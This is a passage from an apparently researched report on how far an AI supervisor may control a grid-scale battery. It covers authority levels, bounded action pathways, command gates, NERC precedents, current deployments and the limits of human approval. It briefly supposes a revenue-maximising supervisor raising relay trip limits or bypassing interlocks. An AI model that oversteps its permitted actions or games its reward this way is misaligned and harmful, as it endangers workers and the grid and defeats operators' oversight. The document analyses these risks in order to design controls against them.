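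The model's ability is also a poor guide to which actions it should be allowed to take. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, grades each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. By that measure, a language model that investigates faults but can only read data has less authority than a simple controller that carries out one pre-approved repair on its own. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also requires that an agent acting without explicit approval be able to reverse the action or limit the damage. It classes changes to source code as reversible, but not control commands for an industrial chemical process.

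A battery setpoint falls between these two examples. After an hour's discharge at 60 MW, the operator can quickly bring the power back to zero, but recharging the battery takes about another hour, and by then the evening peak may have passed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, regardless of who approved it.

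Setting an AI's permissions by department does not work either. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article from September 2026, describes a pilot project at a distribution company in which AI writes into the network-planning data, and contrasts it with a control-room agent from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST that only reads. A rule that allowed AI in the planning office but banned it from the control room would block the read-only agent while letting the other system change records.

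At the example site, the supervisor could hold any of five kinds of authority:

| Authority level | Example | What a mistake can change | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Collect cell temperatures and prices | Nothing in the plant | Nobody needs to |
| Recommend | Display "discharge at 60 MW from 18:00" | The operator's judgement | The operator, who enters the command |
| Prepare | Fill in the complete command | The operator's judgement, including details the operator overlooks | The operator, who approves or rejects it |
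| Adjust | Move the setpoint within bounds | Power within minutes, stored energy over time | The command gate |
| Select | Choose a tested mode or group of relay settings | How equipment responds to later events | Local logic, usually after an operator approves |

Read access is harmless only if the connection cannot also write. On Modbus, for instance, the link that reads a controller's registers can usually change them too, so engineers have to block write commands separately. Permission for one row of the table also need not lead to permission for the next. An owner might let a supervisor adjust the setpoint for years without ever letting it select a relay group.

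### How published schemes grade authority

Two published schemes for the power industry grade an AI's authority differently. Murali Bisa, an architect of AI systems for utilities, proposes one with five levels in T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*. Level 0 is manual operation. At level 1 the AI advises and people act, and at level 2 it prepares actions, such as switching plans, for a person to approve. At level 3 the AI can act only in pre-approved scenarios for locating a fault, isolating it and restoring supply to the healthy parts of the network, and people can override it. Level 4 is full autonomy, which Bisa would forbid for any system connected to the Bulk Electric System, the North American high-voltage grid.

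*Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, published in 2020 by the electrical engineering society VDE, defines six levels of autonomy in grid operation, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At level 0, operators choose setpoints and send them by hand. At level 1, a function informs them or suggests actions. At level 2, an operator switches on a function, which then regulates without further approval. At level 3, the function switches on automatically when a condition the operator defined beforehand is met. A level 4 system handles normal operation and common faults, and calls in an operator for rare faults. A level 5 system needs no operator once people have set its goals and rules and started it.

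| Action at the example site | Bisa | VDE |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a 60 MW discharge | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Prepare the command for approval | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Move the setpoint without approval | Outside the scenarios allowed at level 3 | Level 2 if an operator starts the function, level 3 if a condition does |
| Trip a breaker through a protective relay | Not graded | Level 3 |

VDE finds that current practice reaches only levels 0 to 3. It puts protective relays at level 3, together with automatic load shedding and the tap changers that adjust a transformer's voltage in small steps. These functions share a level because each starts when a condition is met, even though load shedding may cut off thousands of customers and a tap change may barely move the voltage. Level 2 is just as broad, since an AI supervisor that an operator switched on in January and left running all year would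 meet the definition. VDE's levels are useful for describing how people and automation share the work, but they cannot serve as a list of permissions. A team was revising them in June 2024, according to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), a conference talk on the update.

Bisa's scheme comes closer to such a list because it names the actions allowed at level 3. But it appears to contradict itself, because another of its principles requires hardware that lets data flow only out of the control network, with no direct path from the AI to relays or programmable controllers. Bisa does not explain how an AI could then execute even a pre-approved restoration. The scheme is a practitioner's recommendation with no trial results, but it is the more cautious of the two. Under it, an AI supervisor at the example site could prepare a setpoint but not send it.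 Letting the supervisor adjust power by itself goes further than Bisa would, and the case for doing so depends on how tightly engineers can define the action.

### Actions that stay outside the supervisor's authority

For some actions, the supervisor should never do more than recommend. For example, it may report that a trip limit looks wrong, but a protection engineer should then repeat the calculation and follow the site's normal procedure for changing settings. If the supervisor prepared a change that needed only a click, it would be too easy to skip these steps.

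Trip limits come first because a supervisor that could change them could both create a dangerous current and disable the response to it. Suppose the relay at the site's edge sometimes tripped needlessly, and the supervisor raised its set current from 1.1 to 1.5 times the site's rating. The needless trips would stop and revenue would rise. But the inverters can supply only about 1.2 times the rating, so the relay's basic overcurrent curve would never respond to a fault fed by the site. A system trained to maximise revenue would still be rewarded for the change until the first serious fault.

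An interlock bypass is dangerous because the supervisor usually cannot distinguish a real hazard from a broken sensor. If the earthing switch's status is "closed", the switch may be closed with people working on the line, or its position contact may be stuck. Waiting for someone to check costs an hour of revenue, but bypassing the interlock on a wrong guess could kill a worker.

A lockout reset poses a similar problem. Protection locks equipment out after a serious trip so that someone will inspect it before power returns. Once the breaker has opened, the fault current stops and remote measurements may look normal, even though the equipment's insulation is still damaged. A supervisor relying on those measurements could reasonably conclude that the fault had cleared, but resetting the lockout would re-energize it.

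Firmware updates are excluded because range and rate limits cannot restrict what they do. The command gate can check that a requested value of 60 is below a limit of 80, but it cannot check how a new program will behave inside an inverter. An update may also go to all 40 inverters at once, so a single mistake can affect them all and remove the redundancy of having separate machines.

The supervisor should also be barred from operating modes that remove protection, which the Victorian Big Battery fire showed to be dangerous. It should be able to use only modes in which engineers have confirmed that protection stays on, because a list of forbidden modes would miss any that the manufacturer adds later.

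The supervisor must also have no write access to the register of permitted actions or the gate's program, and it must not be able to pass its authority to other software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives delegation its own level, A4, above acting within fixed bounds at A3. A battery site has little need for delegation. If the supervisor could hand its permissions to a second agent, the log might no longer show which system had chosen a command, and the two could issue conflicting commands. Writing these prohibitions into a language model's instructions is not enough. According to Haufe's article, a limit takes effect only when the surrounding software enforces it, for instance through narrow write permissions.

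### What an action pathway must specify

Engineers write an action pathway, a type of command approved in advance with its limits, for everything else the supervisor may do. The table below shows two for the example site. The values are illustrative, and a real site would need studies of its own equipment and grid connection.

| Field | Active power | Group of relay settings |
|---|---|---|
| Authority level | Adjust, without approval for each command | Prepare; an operator approves each change |
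| Preconditions | Plant data under 30 seconds old; estimated charge at expiry between 15% and 85%; direction matches the operator's plan for that hour | Engineers have tested both groups for the present grid arrangement, and the grid operator has agreed to them |
| Range | Up to 80 MW either way, or 2.5 MW per working inverter minus 20 MW if that is less | Group 1 or group 2, chosen by number only |
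| Rate | One new setpoint every 5 minutes, differing by at most 60 MW; output changes by 20 MW per minute | One change per hour |
| Cumulative budget | 280 MWh of charging plus discharging per day; four reversals of direction per day | Two requested changes per day |
| Expiry | 15 minutes, unless the supervisor renews the command | 8 hours, then group 1 if at least 20 inverter breakers are closed |
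| Local permissives | BMS accepts the power; plant controller is healthy and in remote mode; no new setpoint during a frequency disturbance | 20 to 28 inverter breakers closed; voltage normal; relay not timing a fault |
| Rollback | Return to the operator's default for that hour at 20 MW per minute | Selector circuit returns to group 1; an operator can also do this at the relay panel |
| Owner | Plant operations manager | Protection engineer |
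| Log | Request, data used, model version, gate's decision, measured result | Request, approval, breaker count, group the relay reports afterwards |

Preconditions and local permissives are checked by different equipment. The command gate checks preconditions using the data available to it. The equipment that will carry out the action supplies the permissives from its own measurements and can refuse the action even after the gate has approved it. German grid companies have a comparable rule among themselves. According to VDE's paper, one operator's control system does not send commands directly into another's, because whoever carries out the action always checks it first.

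#### The active-power entry

The limit of 80 MW leaves 20 MW free for frequency support, slightly more than the 18.8 MW that the plant controller would add or remove after a change of 0.6 Hz. With four inverters out of service, the site can deliver 90 MW, so the supervisor may command 70 MW. The charge limits of 15% and 85% are each five percentage points inside the battery's permitted range, in case the estimated charge is wrong by that much. The daily budget of 280 MWh covers one full cycle between these limits, at 140 MWh in each direction.

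A planned discharge of 60 MW for an hour now takes one command and three renewals. If the supervisor stops sending commands after the first, the site returns to the operator's default when that command expires after 15 minutes. Expiry is much less useful against a persistent error, because the supervisor will renew the mistaken command each time.

The operator's hourly plan lets the gate catch the wrong-sign command described earlier. If the plan for 18:00 permits only discharging or idling, the gate rejects an order to charge. But if an unexpected surplus of wind power made charging sensible then, the supervisor would have to ask a person to change the plan.

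The frozen temperature reading from the hot afternoon is harder to catch. Checking the data's age works if the reading carries the time at which the container measured it, but not if a computer along the way keeps stamping the old value with the current time. The limit of four reversals a day would at least stop the supervisor from switching the site between charging and discharging all afternoon. A long series of permitted commands might still do harm, but that is a separate problem from writing a single entry.

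#### The relay entry

The two groups, from the earlier example, have low-voltage set currents of 0.4 times the site's rating in group 1 and 0.1 times in group 2. Each working inverter contributes a fault current of 0.03 times the site's rating, so 20 inverters supply 0.6 times the rating and 28 supply 0.84 times. Group 1 trips in 1.7 seconds with 20 inverters and 0.94 seconds with 28. Group 2 trips in 0.38 seconds with 20 inverters and 0.32 seconds with 28.

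Within this band both groups detect the fault, so the supervisor can choose between group 2's speed and group 1's lower risk of a needless trip. Outside it, the selector circuit ignores the supervisor's requests and uses group 2 below 20 inverters, where group 1 soon becomes too slow or stops responding, and group 1 above 28. If the breaker count is right and engineers have tested the whole band, the supervisor cannot choose a group that leaves the site without this protection. The hourly and daily limits exist partly because some relays briefly stop protecting while they change groups.

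Every field needs a value that the gate, the local equipment or an auditor can check. Phrases such as "moderate ramp rate" or "as conditions permit" set no limit. Grid regulation has had this problem before, when NERC submitted standards for automatic grid schemes that left regional organisations to write the criteria later. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, called such documents "fill-in-the-blank" standards and would neither approve these nor send them back until NERC supplied the missing information.

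### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

Remedial action schemes are the closest precedent for an action pathway. They detect particular events on the grid and automatically respond with an action engineers chose in advance, such as disconnecting a generator or some customers. Suppose two lines connect a power station to a city and neither can carry the station's full output alone. Engineers might arm a scheme (make it ready to act) whenever the combined flow exceeds 500 MW. If one line then fails, the scheme cuts the station's output before the other line overheats.

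NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2, 2023) sets out how these schemes get permission to act. The owner must describe the triggering conditions, the actions and the studies behind them. A reliability coordinator, the organisation with the widest view of the grid in that region, normally has four months to review the scheme, and the owner must resolve every problem before putting it into service. A planning coordinator evaluates it again at least every five years. Owners must test most schemes every six years, and they have 120 days to analyse any operation or failure to operate when expected.

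The standard sets separate requirements for dependability, the certainty that a scheme will act when needed, and security, the certainty that it will not act otherwise. If one component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet its performance requirements. If one component malfunctions and sets the scheme off by mistake, the grid must remain stable, with no cascading outages, no equipment above its rating and all voltages within limits.

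A designer can make a scheme more dependable by arming more load or generation than it needs, so that enough will disconnect even if one circuit fails, but an accidental operation will then disconnect more too. NERC accepts this if the grid can withstand losing the full armed amount.

The security test for the active-power entry covers the effect of a permitted command sent at the worst possible moment. With no hourly plan, the supervisor could take the site from 80 MW of discharge to 80 MW of charge in three steps, a swing of 160 MW. In an hour that allows only discharge or idling, the worst loss is 80 MW. The dependability test covers the effect of the supervisor sending nothing at 18:00, when the grid depends on 60 MW from the site. An operator's default of zero would be secure but would leave the grid 60 MW short, so the default for that hour should probably be 60 MW.

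NERC exempts "limited impact" schemes, which cannot contribute to cascading outages or instability, from both single-component tests. As a starting point, it accepts a regional classification that covers schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation. The example site's largest swing is well below both figures. Ten such sites under one supervisor could together swing by 1,600 MW, so the review has to cover everything the supervisor can command.

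Remedial action schemes are a weaker precedent here because their logic is fixed, so a reviewer can check that each set of conditions leads to the intended action. A reviewer cannot check a learned supervisor this way for every situation it may meet. The reviewer can approve the list of actions but must assume that the supervisor may take any of them whenever the preconditions allow. NERC's security test is also too narrow for an AI supervisor, because it considers only the malfunction of one component. A mistaken forecast could lead a supervisor to issue several permitted commands in error while every component worked correctly.

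Under the standard, any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting errors requires a new review. If retraining an AI supervisor counted as such a change, a four-month review each time would make frequent retraining impractical. It is more workable to review the pathways and the gate thoroughly and design them to remain effective whichever model sits above them.

NERC does not require a new review when an owner only changes the level at which a scheme arms, for instance from 500 to 450 MW. That rule is reasonable when the new value comes from an engineering study, but it would be a bad rule for an AI supervisor that could edit the value directly, because a single number can determine whether a relay responds to a fault.

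### A language model that can only open lines

Engineers can also restrict a supervisor by limiting the vocabulary of its commands. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, studied power shutoffs in which a utility disconnects lines to avoid starting wildfires, which may overload the remaining lines. Disconnecting another line sometimes helps, because power flows according to the network's electrical properties and can overload a low-capacity line while a higher-capacity one has room to spare.

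Their language model could produce only two commands, "do_nothing" and "open" followed by a line. It had no command for closing a line, so it could not re-energise one that the utility had shut off for fire safety. It could open at most three additional lines. A program checked that each plan followed the grammar, named only available lines and stayed within the three-line limit. When the model generated several candidate plans and none passed, the system defaulted to doing nothing.

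Chehade and Zhu first trained the model, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to imitate plans from a conventional optimiser that used a simplified description of the grid, ignoring voltage. They trained it further on 440 pairs of plans to prefer the plan in each pair that gave better voltages in a full simulation. They tested it on a standard model grid with 118 connection points and 186 lines.

Before training, the full power-flow calculation found no workable operating state for the model's plans in half of the scenarios. After training, this happened in fewer than 10%. The second round of training also improved typical voltages, though some scenarios remained difficult. A small conventional neural network failed least often, but its plans were occasionally much more expensive.

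Even with this narrow vocabulary, 186 lines and a budget of three allow up to about 1.07 million possible plans, compared with roughly 10⁵⁶ if the model could open any number of lines. Grammar, availability and budget limit which plans the model can choose, but a plan can pass all three checks and still produce unacceptable voltages, so a separate calculation is needed to check its effect on the grid. The default also needs care, because doing nothing avoids a new switching error but leaves any existing overload in place.

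The evidence is preliminary. All the results come from simulation, and Chehade and Zhu split only 200 scenarios between the first round of training and testing. They did not compare the restricted model with one that could also close lines or exceed the budget, so we cannot tell from the study how much the restrictions reduce the benefit.

### Do tight bounds remove the benefit of AI?

If an AI supervisor may do only what engineers have already approved, critics can reasonably ask why the owner should pay for one. Part of the objection is lost earnings, which are easy to estimate for the example site. Suppose power costs $40 per MWh when the battery charges and sells for $200 in the first hour of the evening peak and $150 in the second. Ignoring losses and ramping, a conventional scheduler that uses the full 100 MW and 160 MWh earns $22,600. Within the active-power entry's limits of 80 MW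 and 140 MWh, the same scheduler earns $19,400, or 14% less. The supervisor's better forecasts would have to raise that lower figure by about 16% to make up the difference.

The objection is correct in this case if the conventional scheduler can use the full range, but the reasons for both limits apply to that scheduler too. Of the $3,200 difference, $2,200 comes from the margin for errors in the estimated charge, which would affect a conventional scheduler just as much. The other $1,000 comes from the 20 MW held back for frequency support, which a site that has committed to such support must keep free regardless of what sets the target. A fair comparison would give both systems the same limits. The owner can also recover some of the loss by letting the supervisor prepare commands between 80 and 100 MW for an operator to approve.

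Much of the benefit of AI may also come from tasks other than direct control. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that forecasting, detecting anomalies and recommending corrective action on power grids can become more autonomous while the constraints stay deterministic. A better price forecast is valuable even if the resulting setpoint has to stay below 80 MW. Where owners see little return from AI, the cause may be something other than operating limits. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to AI for electric utilities, cites industry data in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on AI. It attributes most failures to a poor match between business needs and what the organisation can do. The figure covers many industries and does not isolate the effect of operating limits.

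Bounds do more harm in rare emergencies, when a system that can reason about new situations might help most. Engineers can write pathways only for actions they have thought of. A supervisor facing an unfamiliar combination of failures may recommend an action that has no pathway, but a person then has to understand the recommendation and act on it, possibly too late. This drawback is hard to avoid because nobody has tested the supervisor's judgement in such emergencies.

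Sometimes the bounds leave so little to decide that a simpler program would do as well. In the relay entry, the supervisor chooses between two groups when 20 to 28 inverters are running. Its main advantage is access to the maintenance plan, which may show that more inverters will go out of service that afternoon. A calendar entry could give the selector circuit the same information, and an owner who has a calendar should use it instead of the supervisor.

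## How much do AI systems decide today, and when does human approval help?

AI systems in today's grid control rooms mostly read data and prepare work for people. Software that sends commands without human approval is easier to find in battery trading and the cooling of large buildings, where it predates current language models. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart by product name, because companies use "agent" and "autonomous" both for systems that write reports and for systems that control equipment.

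### Control rooms in California, Texas and Germany

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's high-voltage grid, uses a language-model system called Genie to review maintenance outages. When the owner of a line or power station wants to take it out of service, CAISO has to check that the grid can operate without it. Genie looks for anomalies in each request, identifies the transmission paths affected and recommends next steps. An operator can also ask which requests might limit a particular path tomorrow, and Genie answers with references to the requests and procedures it found. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, states that Genie's suggestions are advisory and that operators keep the final decision.

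The software company OATI built Genie as a set of small agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one that picks out keywords, another that searches for similar past outages and others that compile nightly summaries. CAISO's operators tested the agents one at a time so they could trace a wrong answer to a particular task. Genie reviews requests and does not switch lines, so an OATI vice president overstated its authority in telling Latitude Media that California would be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI".

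Most of the performance figures come from the vendor, OATI. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro (2026), a senior vice president of OATI, writes that Genie is now in production. CAISO coordinates outages for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take about 40 hours of staff time to review. If those hours cover only the new requests, people spend about 3.4 minutes on each. Genie analyses more than 500 of them in under eight minutes each night, or about one second per request. CAISO's own *California ISO 2025 year in review* still called the project a pilot, though it may have moved into production since then.

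The eight-minute figure measures the computer's work. Latitude Media reported that the first test of success would be whether operators spend less time on reviews, and that CAISO was still working out how long reviews took without Genie. Khuhro gives no new figure for staff time and no rate of missed problems, so the benefit to operators remains unproven. Some of Genie's agents start work by themselves when an event occurs, and OATI calls these autonomous. They still produce only analysis and alerts, which puts them at the "recommend" level of authority.

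The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses machine learning mainly for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool that predicts the state of charge of every battery on its system, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly steps for the next week. The tool averages the results of several models and adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather. It would therefore predict the state of charge of a battery like the one at the example site, but it would not send that battery a setpoint.

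ERCOT is also developing a tool to find the causes of strange market prices. Most of these prices come from wrong input data in the program that dispatches power stations, which is a conventional optimiser with no language model. ERCOT's current rule-based checks have missed some errors for more than six months, so the program can act on bad data for that long before anyone notices. ERCOT lists language models that recommend emergency actions, such as cutting power to some customers, only as a potential use.

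GridCompanion, a read-only control-room agent developed by Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, has the most clearly documented limits. It uses a language model to run programmed analysis tools and reports the results. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST states that the system does not intervene in grid operation and that the operator remains responsible. Haufe therefore describes it as effectively an assistant, although it is called an agent. According to Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future*, a pilot with three German grid operators began in February 2026, and the system could support staff within one or two years.

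Fraunhofer's reason for building it is a staff shortage. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that many grid operators lack experienced staff while their decisions grow more complex, and Fraunhofer says training a control-room operator takes one to two years. An AI system that needed an operator's approval for every small step would use up the time it was meant to save.

### Planning agents at Duke Energy

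Planning leaves more time for human review than control does. Before a new solar farm or battery can connect, engineers have to study whether the grid can carry its power. These studies have become a bottleneck in the United States, where more than 2,000 GW of generation and storage were waiting for a connection at the end of 2025. The utility Duke Energy uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare the data and run parts of the studies. Conventional simulation software runs the physics calculations, and Duke's engineers make the final decisions, as T&D World reports.

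AWS claims that the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Duke has confirmed that its engineers lead the work and gain time for judgement, but the figure comes from AWS, the vendor. An agent that enters the wrong rating for a transformer can lead engineers to a wrong conclusion, even though it doesn't control the transformer. But the engineers have weeks to repeat the calculation, while the operator of a running battery may have two minutes to respond.

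### Software that already sends commands

Battery trading is different because nobody has time to approve each transaction. Tesla describes Autobidder as a trading and control platform that can run batteries autonomously. In eastern Australia, large batteries use such software to choose the prices at which they will buy and sell. Every five minutes, the market operator's dispatch program uses the bids it has received to calculate a new power target, in megawatts, for each battery. A battery receives 288 targets a day, and no person approves them individually.

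Automatic setpoints are therefore already normal for grid batteries. The example site would be new in giving a learned model wide freedom to choose them. Tesla's description is evidence that batteries run without individual approvals, but it is weaker evidence of how much a learned model decides, because a conventional optimiser can also trade autonomously.

The use of AI in Google's data centres is better documented. In 2016, the company used neural networks from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, to recommend settings for pumps, fans and chillers, and operators entered the settings by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could act by itself. The new version read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different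 actions would change energy use, and chose an action within safety limits. The local control system checked the action again before carrying it out, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

Google, which developed the system, reported that direct control saved about 12% of cooling energy at first and about 30% after nine months, as the system collected more data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial buildings. The buildings and the methods of comparison differed, so the smaller savings do not show that the technology got worse, but they suggest that another owner should not expect 30%.

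The cooling system is a useful precedent because it went from advising operators to acting within limits they controlled. It supports the example site's active-power pathway less directly, because a wrong battery setpoint affects the wider grid, where other plants have to make up the difference while the error lasts. A data hall usually warms up over minutes, and its conventional controller can restore its temperature.

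The table summarises what each system can change and who reports it.

| System | What it can write to or change | Who makes the final decision | Main source of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | Reports, alerts and answers | Outage reviewers and operators | CAISO on authority; OATI on production use and speed |
| Forecasting at ERCOT | Forecasts for staff | ERCOT staff | ERCOT |
| GridCompanion | Reports; its connection to grid systems is read-only | Control-room operators | Fraunhofer, the developer |
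| Planning agents at Duke Energy | Study data and simulation runs | Duke's engineers | Duke on authority; AWS on time saved |
| Autobidder | Market bids and battery operation | Software within its owner's settings; the market's dispatch program | Tesla, the vendor |
| Google's cooling control | Cooling equipment, within limits | Software, with local checks and operator override | Google, the developer |

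### Language-model agents on simulated grids

Researchers have given language models more freedom on simulated grids than these companies give them in control rooms. GridMind, which Jin, Kim and Kwon presented in 2025, lets a user ask in ordinary language how to meet demand most cheaply or what would happen if a line failed. The language model interprets the question and calls a conventional solver to do the calculation. GridMind gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model the researchers tried. GridDebugAgent, another language-model agent, has also worked only on simulated grids.

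The arrangement is sensible because the solver calculates the numbers, so the language model does not have to guess them. The model is still responsible for setting up the right problem. At the example site, if four of the 40 inverters were out of service and the model had not checked, the solver would assume all 40 were working and its results would not apply to the actual grid.

Schäfer and Kummerow tested an agent whose work is closer to that of an AI supervisor. In simulation, it consistently relieved overloaded lines across several scenarios by rearranging the network or changing transformer taps. Simulated measurements are usually complete and up to date, however, and an agent can be consistently wrong when its data are wrong.

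At the conference session that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported from laboratory experience that language models invent categories of grid data that do not exist and sometimes write a query in the wrong language. He also warned that stale data can lead an agent to invalid answers and, in the worst case, contribute to cascading failures. Software can easily catch an invented category because the query fails, but stale data, such as the frozen temperature reading on the hot afternoon, are harder to catch.

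### What the authorities advise

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time system operations advises the industry to give the operator the final input, but it is not an enforceable standard. NERC's mandatory cyber security standards, known as CIP, mostly predate generative AI and, according to a post on Energy Central, neither permit nor forbid it. A utility cannot treat the lack of a ban as permission, because the rules for protecting control systems apply whatever software runs on them.

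CISA and ASD's ACSC go somewhat further in their joint guidance of December 2025, co-written with agencies from several other countries. They advise owners to "limit active control" of physical equipment by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency, but they do not advise forbidding it. For AI that updates control logic directly, the guidance suggests using thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person should step in. Under this guidance, a system could act routinely and stop for a person in defined circumstances.

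Safety is a stronger reason for human approval than latency. A person is slower than almost any AI system, so requiring approval increases latency. The sensible way to deal with latency is to leave fast functions with the local controllers, as the example site does, and use people for decisions that can wait.

None of this establishes how often the person should step in. Approving one plan a day is very different work from clicking 288 times a day, though both keep an operator in the loop.

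### The workload of approving every command

If the AI supervisor at the example site issues a command every five minutes, it issues 288 a day. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take 9.6 hours a day, or 3.2 hours of each eight-hour shift, for one battery. Ten such sites would require 96 hours of review a day, which would occupy four operators on duty around the clock, with no breaks or other duties.

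Two minutes is less than the 3.4 minutes that CAISO's staff seem to spend on an outage request, although a setpoint is usually simpler. Cutting the review to 20 seconds would reduce the total to 1.6 hours, but the operator would have time to do little more than check that the number looks familiar.

A two-minute review also leaves the data behind a command at least two minutes old, but the active-power pathway requires plant data less than 30 seconds old. The command gate therefore has to check the preconditions again after the operator approves. Otherwise, if an inverter failed during the review, the gate could pass an approved command for power that the site could no longer deliver.

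When each command lasts longer, the operator spends less time on approvals, but the site responds more slowly to new information. The pathway lets a setpoint stand for 15 minutes, so a supervisor that sent one command every 15 minutes would need 96 approvals a day, or 3.2 hours at two minutes each. Approving hourly commands would take 48 minutes a day, but at that rate the operator would be close to approving a schedule.

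### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Even with enough time, people tend to accept a computer's advice when they have the information to reject it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with students on a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The aid was right most of the time. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it responded to 97%. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the other instruments were correct and contradicted it.

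At the battery site, an operator who waits for a help request from the AI supervisor may miss an event, while an operator who approves each command may follow a wrong recommendation. Switching from one design to the other may therefore replace one error with the other.

Training and experience reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%.

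The experiments show that an owner should not assume a reviewer will catch nearly every wrong command. However, none of the participants were running a battery, so their error rates should not go into a risk calculation for one. A battery operator can often compare a command with a written plan, while a radiologist has to grade an ambiguous image. But operators also work long, quiet shifts, which probably makes them more likely to miss errors.

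*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt where the AI was better. An operator is so most useful for judgements that the supervisor makes badly, such as whether a maintenance crew's phone call changes the plan. Asking the operator to check whether 58 MW would earn more than 60 MW is likely to make the decision worse.

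#### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple comparison shows which commands deserve a review. Let e be the share of commands that are wrong, c the share of wrong commands the operator catches, and L the loss from a wrong command that gets through. The operator also refuses a share r of the good commands, which costs G each time, and every review costs T in working time. Approval pays when

e × c × L > (1 − e) × r × G + T.

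Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator catches 70% of the wrong commands but also refuses 5% of the good ones. Each review takes two minutes of the operator's time, which costs $2, and each needless refusal loses $50 in trading. Approval then costs an average of about $4.50 per command, so it pays only if a wrong command does more than about $6,400 of damage. If a command has the wrong sign and a battery charges at 60 MW instead of discharging at 60 MW, the grid is 10 MWh short after five minutes. At $200 per MWh, that shortfall is worth $2,000, so on these numbers reviewing every setpoint costs more than it saves.

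If the error lasts for the 41 minutes it takes to fill the battery, the shortfall is 82 MWh, worth $16,400. Noticing the error within a few intervals would prevent most of that loss. An alarm that sounds whenever the site charges contrary to the operator's plan would catch it that quickly without 288 reviews, and the gate's check against the hourly plan would block the command before it ran.

With the same numbers and 288 commands a day, one wrong command arrives about every three and a half days, while the operator refuses about 14 good ones daily. Only about one refusal in 72 is correct. An operator who sees that record, or whose manager sees it, will learn to refuse less, and will then raise fewer false alarms but also catch a smaller share of the wrong commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives for the AI's warnings, and the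 comparison is just as useful for the people who check the AI.

Operators find it harder to stay alert for errors as an AI supervisor becomes more reliable. If it errs once in 10,000 commands, an operator may go a month without seeing a mistake. Requiring approval of every command may therefore be most effective early in a trial, when errors are frequent and staff are still learning to recognize them.

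### Approval per command, by exception or in advance

Approval per command suits actions that are rare, hard to reverse or able to change how the site responds later. The relay pathway allows two requested changes a day, so at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take a manageable 20 minutes. A protection engineer can help if the operator is unsure. If nobody answers, the request should lapse and the present settings group should stay in force. Treating silence as consent would allow a change to go ahead when the operator was too busy to look at it.

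Under approval by exception, the supervisor acts within its limits and a person decides only the unusual cases. At the example site, these could include discharging between 80 and 100 MW, which the supervisor may not do alone under the pathway, or reversing the direction in the operator's plan. If 3% of the 288 daily commands needed approval, the operator would review about nine a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about an hour and a half in total, so the operator would have time to check the data properly.

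The conditions that send a case to the operator should be fixed tests in the gate, such as a power limit or a disagreement between two measurements. If the supervisor chose which cases to send, it would not send those where it was confidently wrong. Too many conditions, however, would bring back the workload of approving everything.

Advance approval suits frequent actions that engineers can study beforehand and operators can quickly correct. The pathway and the hourly plan are both forms of advance approval. An operator who spends half an hour each afternoon approving tomorrow's 24 hourly entries can compare them with the weather forecast and the maintenance calendar. This allows more than a minute for each entry and takes about a twentieth of the time that 288 reviews would need. However, a plan approved at 15:00 may be wrong by 03:00, so someone has to be able to change it at short notice.

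Haufe's tests for how much autonomy a step should have include its effect, reversibility and frequency. When an action is frequent, mistakes have more chances to occur and a reviewer has less time to find them. For routine setpoints, operators are therefore more useful approving the limits and watching the results than approving each change.

When an operator approves a plan in advance, software still makes nearly every decision. An operator who approved a plan twelve hours ago has not considered the present command, so calling it "human approved" would be misleading. But when each command needs separate approval, the operator often clicks "approve" after a few seconds and then takes the blame for a decision the design gave them no real chance to judge. Records should at least distinguish commands that a person reviewed from commands that an approved plan allowed.

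### What an operator needs in order to refuse

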